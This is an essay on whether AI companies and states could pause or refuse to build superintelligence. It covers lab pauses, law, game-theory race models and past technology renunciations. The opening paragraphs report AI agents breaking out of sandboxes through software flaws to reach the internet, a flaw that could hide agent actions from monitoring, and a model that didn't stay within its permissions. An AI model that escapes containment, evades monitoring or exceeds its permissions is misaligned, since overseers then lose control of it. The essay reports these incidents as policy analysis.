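OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

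OpenAI announced this only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. So OpenAI itself judged whether it was safe to resume training, which it wanted to do.

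These pauses are weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than they might seem. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which is bad for business as well as dangerous. A company can pause to deal with such a problem without deciding to give up AI development.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI lost a product while its rivals kept selling theirs. It doesn't seem to have abandoned the series, though, since Zvi was already expecting version 6.2 when he reviewed Anthropic's prospectus a few weeks later.

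Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the most ambitious proposal from the head of a laboratory. He argues that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He wants outside evaluators inside the companies, an agreement among companies about speed, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic accepted the evaluators immediately but, on Zvi's reading of the prospectus, won't do the rest alone. Staff made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but they can't stop a training run unless they are also prepared to stop working.

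Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. In September he suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. A company can indeed fix a faulty model without waiting for its competitors, but Amodei worries that all the companies are learning to build powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to control them, and delaying one model does little to close that gap. Zuckerberg's refusal matters more than one vote out of five or six usually would, because if the others will slow down only when everybody does, one company can release them all from the agreement.

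On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it didn't stop any training. It may be useful later, since an auditor already working inside a company could check whether the company was keeping to a real limit.

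On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a promise that goes further than his company's policy. He said Anthropic would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He made no exception for when a rival is close behind. Taken literally, this would be a refusal to build unsafe AI whatever competitors did, though not a refusal to build superintelligence.

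Amodei's promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's prospectus. By Zvi's account, the company's central plan is recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. It also admits that its models could then improve faster than its safety work. If that happens, Amodei will have to break his promise or let investors down. Nobody outside the company is responsible for deciding whether he is confident enough, so a broken promise might be hard to detect.

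### Is capitalism to blame?

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo thinks the economic system is the real problem. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, assumes that engineers have solved alignment, and asks what would happen if superintelligence then arrived in an economy that governments had largely left to the market. His argument starts from the earnings that firms keep for themselves. In simplified form, these are

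*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*,

where *F* is what firms produce, *w* is wages, *L* is labour, *i* is the return paid to owners, *δ* is wear and tear, *K* is capital and *g* is net taxes.

Firms that keep more of their earnings can grow faster, so they gradually displace the others, as in natural selection, even if nobody wants this to happen. Superintelligence would then remove most of the technical limits on raising production and cutting costs. Wages would fall to subsistence level, or to nothing if machines were cheaper than people. Machines would replace senior managers too. Firms that paid no dividends would outgrow firms that did, so eventually even the owners would get nothing. The economy could keep growing as firms sold to each other, without making any human better off.

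Pueyo finds some hope in this, because it gives the rich a reason to want change. He favours degrowth, a movement that wants economies to use less energy and material and to share more. Voters would control markets, and firms would publish a "common good balance sheet" of their social and environmental performance, which could include how dangerous their software is. Customers and governments would favour firms with good scores. He expects AI to develop more slowly if firms face less pressure to compete. But he doesn't call for a halt, and he admits that deciding democratically how far to develop AI would still be hard.

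Anthropic fits the beginning of Pueyo's theory rather well. Its founders worry about extinction and control most of the shareholders' votes, yet they still think they must automate their own research to keep up. But natural selection, which drives the competition in his theory, works on large populations, and only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI. Their leaders know each other and can negotiate, unlike animals competing for food. The theory is better at explaining why one company won't stop alone than at showing that the companies couldn't all agree to stop.

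History also suggests that capitalism isn't solely to blame for dangerous races. The Soviet Union had no private shareholders, but it tested an atomic bomb in 1949. It later signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the United States, the government built the first atomic bomb for reasons other than profit. Abolishing private companies therefore wouldn't guarantee an end to dangerous races, because governments have their own reasons to compete.

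Pueyo could answer that he objects to growth more than to private ownership, and that Soviet planners were obsessed with growth too. They were, but they built bombs because they feared the Americans, even though the money could have gone into faster growth. A better answer is that a race can have more than one cause, and addressing one can help even if races also happen without it. Private investors are paying for much of the present race, and it would probably be slower with less of their money.

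Time is a bigger problem for Pueyo's proposal. He warns that it would have to succeed before societies become too dependent on automated markets to reverse course. Replacing the world's economic system would surely take decades, much longer than changing a few laws, and some of the people most worried about superintelligence fear it could arrive next year.

### Laws that could change the incentive

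Competition law currently makes a joint halt harder, because an agreement among rivals to stop improving their products looks a lot like a cartel. In 1969 the US government sued the big car makers for agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence. An AI company's lawyers might therefore warn it against even a sincere agreement to pause.

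Companies don't want to stop alone, though they are legally free to. Several say they want to stop together, but an agreement to do so could violate antitrust law. Congress could solve this by exempting safety agreements, preferably with a regulator to check that companies weren't using them to raise prices. It could also impose a limit itself. Companies may lawfully campaign together for such a limit, so antitrust law gives them little reason not to ask for one.

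Company law is less of an obstacle to stopping than people often suppose. Directors of ordinary American companies have wide discretion over business decisions. Anthropic has more freedom than most because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' money against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't simply vote to replace a chief executive who stops. But they can sell their shares, which can make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

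These arrangements allow Anthropic to stop but don't require it to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance those interests, so the rest of the public can't enforce that duty. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for such a company. Investors don't seem to have minded much, since the shares sold for more than the $70 to $78 Anthropic had proposed. Perhaps they doubted that the public purpose would ever cost them much.

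Making companies pay for the harm they cause would strengthen the incentive to be careful. Several advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. But a company can't pay out more than it has. If a court set damages at $10 million per death, a $2 trillion company would run out of money after 200,000 deaths, and any further deaths would cost its owners nothing. Insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warns that the whole industry may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

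Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Companies would then pay for some of the risk while they still had the money. This would make reckless training less profitable, but it wouldn't stop a company that expected to earn more than it would pay in damages.

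Public ownership would remove the pressure of a share price and could put competing laboratories under one owner, who could order all of them to stop. Anthropic lists nationalization among its risks, according to Nolan. But a government might want superintelligence for its army, and might be less careful than the company it took over. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A government that owned Anthropic could have overruled that refusal.

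Partial government ownership of AI companies might be even worse. The Japanese government owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, so it earns money from the cigarettes that its health ministry wants people to give up. A government with a large stake in AI would have the same conflict of interest whenever someone proposed a halt.

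## National rivalry and the logic of a race between states

A government could make every AI company under its control stop, whatever their investors wanted, but it would still have rivals abroad. Many Americans fear that if America stopped and China didn't, China would build superintelligence first and could then dictate to everybody else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that most critics of the *Statement on Superintelligence* make a similar objection. The critics grant that a halt might be better for everyone, but think each country would gain by breaking it. Whether they are right depends on what a country would want to do if it knew its rival had stopped.

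### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to the research organization RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

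Here is the same game between two countries, with the payoffs that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes to people who favour racing. America's payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers only show how each country ranks the outcomes.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China stops, America gets 4 points by racing and only 3 by stopping. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and nothing by stopping. Racing is better for America either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both stopped. A promise to stop wouldn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

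Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the payoffs look more like this:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust game. America does best by stopping if China stops and by racing if China races. Two outcomes are stable, both sides stopping and both sides racing, because in each case neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. With these numbers, America should stop if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will. In the prisoner's dilemma, America does better by racing even if it is certain that China will stop.

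### Which game is it?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first well-known model of an AI race. In it, several teams build advanced AI, and each chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The risk of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Teams sacrifice more safety when they strongly dislike the idea of a rival winning. Knowing each other's progress can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind will take risks to catch up. The teams can't choose to stop. Roussel and colleagues also point out that the model doesn't allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning, which leaves out the main reason for wanting to stop.

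RAND has published work that supports both games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is named after one of them, but according to Roussel and colleagues its model bridges the two and includes states' beliefs about the costs of AGI and when it will arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. In a third RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that America prepare for the dangers of advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow it. That may be prudent, but a government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone could hardly rely on preparing for it.

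Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum modify the prisoner's dilemma above so that each side gets 1 instead of 2 when both race, because a race makes war and loss of control more likely. A race also leaves less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI.

They also lower the prize for racing alone from 4 to 3. To dominate a rival, a country might need AI many generations ahead of the rival's, and it will struggle to get that far ahead while spies can steal its models. If AI improves explosively, humans may lose control of it, and then no country would have won.

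They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but it is still weakly dominant. If the rival stops, racing and stopping now both bring 3. If the rival races, racing still brings 1 and stopping brings nothing. A country would therefore never do worse by racing than by stopping, and might do better. The game becomes a trust game only if stopping together is worth more than racing alone. They do argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, so this is a small extra assumption, but their conclusion depends on it.

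Katzke and Futerman derive the trust game from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed superpower. If it could, other powers might go to war before they let anyone finish it, a system that escaped its makers' control could defeat them too, and whoever commanded it could overthrow their own country's constitution. So anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for should also think that racing is extremely dangerous.

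That is a good argument, but it doesn't show that racing is more dangerous than losing, as one of their examples illustrates. America is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about national survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But this reasoning assumes that domination by China is as bad as extinction. If the whole 20% were a risk of domination, and America considered extinction more than twice as bad, it would hold back.

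People have disagreed sharply about this comparison. Some Americans in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". But when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

### Putting a number on catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues turn that disagreement into a number. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement, but anyone can check the mathematics. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. The model has four main quantities for equally capable rivals:

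- Winner's advantage, *W*. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- Cost of lost control, *C*. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, whoever caused it.
- Safety, *s*. This is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that paused and 0.85 for one that raced, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers.
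- Uncertainty, *σ*. The less anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence, the less extra speed helps. In the main case it is 0.1.

If *W* is 1, *C* is how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, as a multiple of how much better victory is than defeat. Someone who would rather be dead than Red has a negative *C*, and Compton's would be very high.

A state's expected payoff is

*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*],

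where *p* is its chance of winning, *s* its own safety and *s′* its rival's. Equal rivals who make the same choice each have a 50% chance. A state that races while the other pauses has a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)), or about 82%. With *W* at 1, the formula gives these payoffs:

| Own choice and rival's choice | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
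| Race while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. The second is a trust game. In the third, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

The borders between these games are easy to find. Against a rival that pauses, racing is worth 0.6949 − 0.1226*C* and pausing is worth 0.5, so the two are equal when *C* is 1.59. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C* and pausing 0.1824 − 0.1226*C*, and these are equal when *C* is about 8.86. The borders move if the other quantities change:

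| Assumptions | Only racing is stable | Trust game | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |

A government that expects to get some of the benefits even if it loses has less reason to race. Doubling the uncertainty, *σ*, has an even larger effect, but nobody knows how to measure it, so the exact borders aren't reliable. The useful result is that the same two countries could be in either game, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

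Inside the trust range, the trust each side needs varies a lot with *C*. When *C* is 2, each side should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that the other will, but when *C* is 5, 20% confidence is enough. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point in general terms, that the more both sides fear a race, the less certain they have to be of each other.

Roussel and colleagues think that fear is growing. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and that year's summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could be catastrophic. However, Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Voters and scientists may be more worried than they were, but the outcome of this game depends on how worried the people who make the decision are.

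### Pausing alone

If one of two equal rivals pauses and the other races on, the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12.3%, because the racer wins 82% of the time and carries a 15% risk when it does. The rival that pauses sacrifices a lot for a small reduction in risk, which seems to confirm the critics' view that stopping alone is futile.

But it assumes that the rival carries on regardless. Anywhere in the trust range, a rival that is convinced the other side has paused does better by pausing too, and the risk in the model then falls to zero. An unconditional refusal could therefore lead the rival to pause, by removing the fear that made it race. An offer to stop if the rival stops could do the same, but each side would then have to be sure of the other before either moved. After an unconditional refusal, only the rival needs convincing, though it would want inspections or other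 evidence stronger than a speech.

Pausing first might be worth trying even if the rival probably wouldn't follow. Suppose both states are racing and *C* is 5. If one pauses, its payoff rises from −0.33 to 0.50 if its rival follows and falls to −0.43 if it doesn't. On average, the state gains by pausing if the chance of the rival following is above about 11%. Pausing makes less sense if the rival worries much less about catastrophe. A rival with a *C* of 1, for example, will race even against a state it fully trusts.

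Who pauses also matters. Suppose one country is far enough ahead that it would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. If only the leader pauses, it still has a 62% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5.7%. If only the laggard pauses, the risk falls only to 14.6%. The leader should pause whatever the laggard does once *C* is above 1.35, but the laggard will keep racing until *C* reaches 3.56. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "Subversion", because the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution.

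American officials usually say that their country is ahead. If they are right, a pause by America would reduce the danger more than a pause by any other country, and America could pause with the least risk of falling behind. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar point in 2024 as an argument for racing, since a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that he assumed America would want to use its lead that way, and that China wouldn't attack before America won.

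### Refusing for good

In this model, a state that "pauses" keeps working toward superintelligence, but slowly and safely. It has a 50% chance of getting there first if both states pause, and about 18% if the other races. One of them always gets there, so even the model's best outcome, in which both work carefully, is closer to pacing than to refusal.

The following variant uses the same numbers for two equal states with *W* at 1, but it isn't in the paper. Suppose a state that refuses can never win, and its rival is certain to race. The refuser's payoff is −0.15*C*, since the rival wins and has a 15% chance of losing control. If the state races, its payoff is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is. Even Compton should race, because refusing would give up the chance of winning without making a catastrophe any less likely.

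This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. The models differ on this point, because competition makes teams careless in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Suppose a lone racer is safe 85% of the time, but competition between two racers makes the winner safe only 70% of the time. Racing is then worth 0.35 − 0.3*C*, refusing is still worth −0.15*C*, and refusing is better when *C* is above 2.33.

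The 70% figure is made up, but the assumption behind it is reasonable, because a state that knows its only competitor has given up can take its time. The loser of a race might also carry on and finish a second dangerous system. Roussel and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model but suggest adding it. If either effect is large, a country that fears catastrophe enough has a selfish reason to refuse even if its rival will never stop.

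Such a refusal would make the rival stop only if the rival's *C* is high enough. Suppose each country values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, the same as a mutual pause in the original model. A rival that races against a refuser is certain to win and gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so it will stop if its *C* is above 2.33, which happens to be the same figure as before. A *C* above 1.59 was enough when the other state only paused. It's harder to get a rival to follow a permanent refusal because it has to give up both a certain victory and the prize. If it values a world without superintelligence at only 0.2, its *C* must be above 4.33.

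Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think no real rival is like that, since governments respond to what others do, and a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. This is a fair point about the next few years, but it is less convincing for a government that learns its rival is a month from building superintelligence.

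### What Washington and Beijing say

Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. These statements fit the prisoner's dilemma, with *W* close to 1 and hardly any mention of *C*.

American policy has been less consistent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country that is really racing avoids anything that would slow its own AI and tries to slow its competitors'. America does some of both. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies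 to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. But America also lets Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip one step below the best, which a country in an all-out race presumably wouldn't allow.

There is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no clear sign of it in China's public statements or actions. It quotes the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Companies that want less regulation have an interest in promoting this story.

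But China's public conduct isn't conclusive, since the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes the Statement, points out that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build it, but not that the Chinese government is trying to get there before America, just as Meta's plans wouldn't show what Trump wants.

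Some Chinese scholars take the danger seriously. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the risk from superintelligence existential and argues that thinking of such a system as a tool is a mistake. It also cites the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's view that AI safety is a global public good. That view resembles Roussel and colleagues' assumption that everyone is harmed by a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

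They propose "intelligent contracts" between humans and machines rather than a halt, and none of the report's seven key points is a ban. Under these contracts, a system would suspend any serious conflict and leave people to decide it. They also observe that a state may abandon an agreement it made only out of necessity once it becomes strong enough. An agreement to halt would have the same weakness if one side came to believe it could win safely.

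It's hard to say which game the American and Chinese governments are playing. American leaders often talk as if it were a prisoner's dilemma, while Chinese leaders mostly talk about safety and control. If America races because it wrongly believes that China is racing, China may start racing in response and make the belief true.

### The superintelligence dialogue

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The other main result was a direct line for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set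 up AI safety channel*). If officials use that term for all AI, it will be harder to negotiate a ban on the kind that greatly exceeds humans.

On November 10, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Nine days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said America opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

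Bessent described the most concrete result afterwards. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations on its own. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

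None of these results limits how capable an AI either country may build. Keeping humans in charge of military operations reduces the risk of an accidental war, but a country could honour that agreement completely and still lose control of a superintelligence in a laboratory.

The talks could still help in a trust game. If a Chinese model escaped its test environment and Beijing reported it promptly, Washington would have some reason to believe what Beijing said next. Shared test results could also persuade both governments that loss of control is more likely or worse than they had thought. In a prisoner's dilemma none of this would be enough, because each government would still do better by building superintelligence even if it trusted the other to refrain.

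The chip dispute hinders the dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November 16 chip rules, issued three days before the summit. A government that thinks the other side is trying to cripple its industry will find it harder to believe an offer to stop. But a country with fewer chips would also be slower in a race, so the same rules could make a pause less risky for America. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

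### Pride and elections

All of these models assume that a state wants security and prosperity and chooses the best way to get them. States also want to be admired. In October 1946, British ministers were close to deciding that they couldn't afford an atomic bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, whose American counterpart had just talked down to him, insisted that Britain must have one with a "bloody Union Jack" on top of it. He didn't fear an American attack, because America was Britain's closest ally.

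The model of Roussel and colleagues can include national pride. Suppose a country's *C* is 2.5, which puts it in the trust range, and that national glory then doubles the value of winning over losing. The harm from catastrophe is unchanged but is now half as large relative to what the country stands to gain, so its *C* falls to 1.25 and it will race even if it trusts its rival completely. Governments that describe AI as a contest for national greatness may therefore rule out a settlement they could otherwise have reached.

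Pride might also support refusal, if a country came to see itself as the one wise enough to stop. That would be easier if the public admired restraint, and Americans seem open to it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites figures, found by an AI agent, from a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

Public opinion doesn't decide policy by itself. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational player, but they admit that each contains many smaller games. An American president faces congressional or presidential elections every two years, and a catastrophe that might happen after he leaves office can easily matter less to him than losing a contest with China before then. A politician can also win votes by claiming that the country is falling behind. John F. Kennedy did so in 1960, when he warned of a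 "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although America was well ahead.

Domestic politics also affects what the two leaders choose to discuss. The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections shortly before the leaders met in Shenzhen. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought a deal on farm goods would help Trump at home and be much easier to reach than one on AI or chips. He also thought easy agreements could build trust for harder ones. They could, but the two sides might equally keep making easy agreements until it was too late for the harder ones.

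Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem between their countries. Friendship between two leaders may be enough to start a halt, but Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor will have to decide again whether to trust China.

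## Technologies that states and scientists have renounced

Leaders sometimes stand by a predecessor's decision to renounce a technology. Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in November 1969, and no president since has reversed his decision. He didn't wait for the Soviet Union to go first, and the U.S. State Department's official history calls the decision "unilateral". Whether such cases should encourage people trying to stop superintelligence depends on why people refused, what they lost by refusing and who cheated.

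### Germ weapons

Nixon ordered America's stocks of biological weapons destroyed and limited research to defence. His reasons were mostly practical. According to his speechwriter William Safire, he said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Since America didn't need biological weapons to deter anyone, it could give them up whatever the Soviets did.

Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article suggests that planners feared poorer countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb", so Nixon wanted to give the misleading impression that they were useless. Anger at home and abroad over American herbicides in Vietnam probably also contributed to his decision to renounce biological weapons.

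The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended the ban to every state that joined, but it did not provide for inspections. After signing, the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme, partly under cover of a civilian drug organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The United States voiced suspicions the next year but learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

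Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme. They were wrong, although Senate investigators did find in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. The Soviet Union sped up its own programme even though the United States had stopped, which counts against the hope that a country could end a race by stopping first.

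The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but still no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). In August, governments were again discussing compliance and verification, with five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a 2027 review conference (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026).

### Three states without the bomb

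South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Some historians suspect that the white government also didn't want a black government to inherit the bombs. De Klerk revealed the program only in 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compared production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing.

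Sweden began nuclear weapons research in 1945 and by the 1960s could probably have built a bomb within a few years. Many Social Democrats, especially in the party's women's organization, opposed building one on moral grounds. Military planners increasingly preferred to spend the money on aircraft and other conventional forces, and they expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

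Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine sent them all to Russia by 1996 in return for reactor fuel, aid, and a promise by Russia, America and Britain to respect its borders. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Nobody knows whether Ukraine could have turned the warheads into a usable deterrent. But any government asked to give up superintelligence in exchange for a security guarantee will remember what happened to Ukraine.

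### Biologists who stopped

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. Biologists expected the pause to be temporary, and it lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

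The rules that followed came under more strain. By 1977 several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which was worth a great deal of money. A team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules only after this race began, when it used a piece of carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health hadn't yet certified. *Science* reported the breach that September. The researchers had destroyed the material, and nobody was hurt.

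Heritable gene editing changes embryos in ways that their descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to make babies this way until the technique was safe and had "broad societal consensus". The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets much the same conditions. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and hadn't warned the public. A Chinese court jailed him for three years.

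The norm against heritable editing held after He Jiankui violated it. A third child was later born from his project, but no one else is confirmed to have repeated his experiment. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, and none expressly permitted it. Most couples who carry a genetic disease have an alternative to editing, because clinics can test their embryos and implant a healthy one. A ban on superintelligence might not survive a first violation, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could affect everyone, whereas He Jiankui's experiment affected three children.

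### Mirror life

Life on Earth builds its proteins from "left-handed" molecules and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species, including humans. They concluded that no one should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous.

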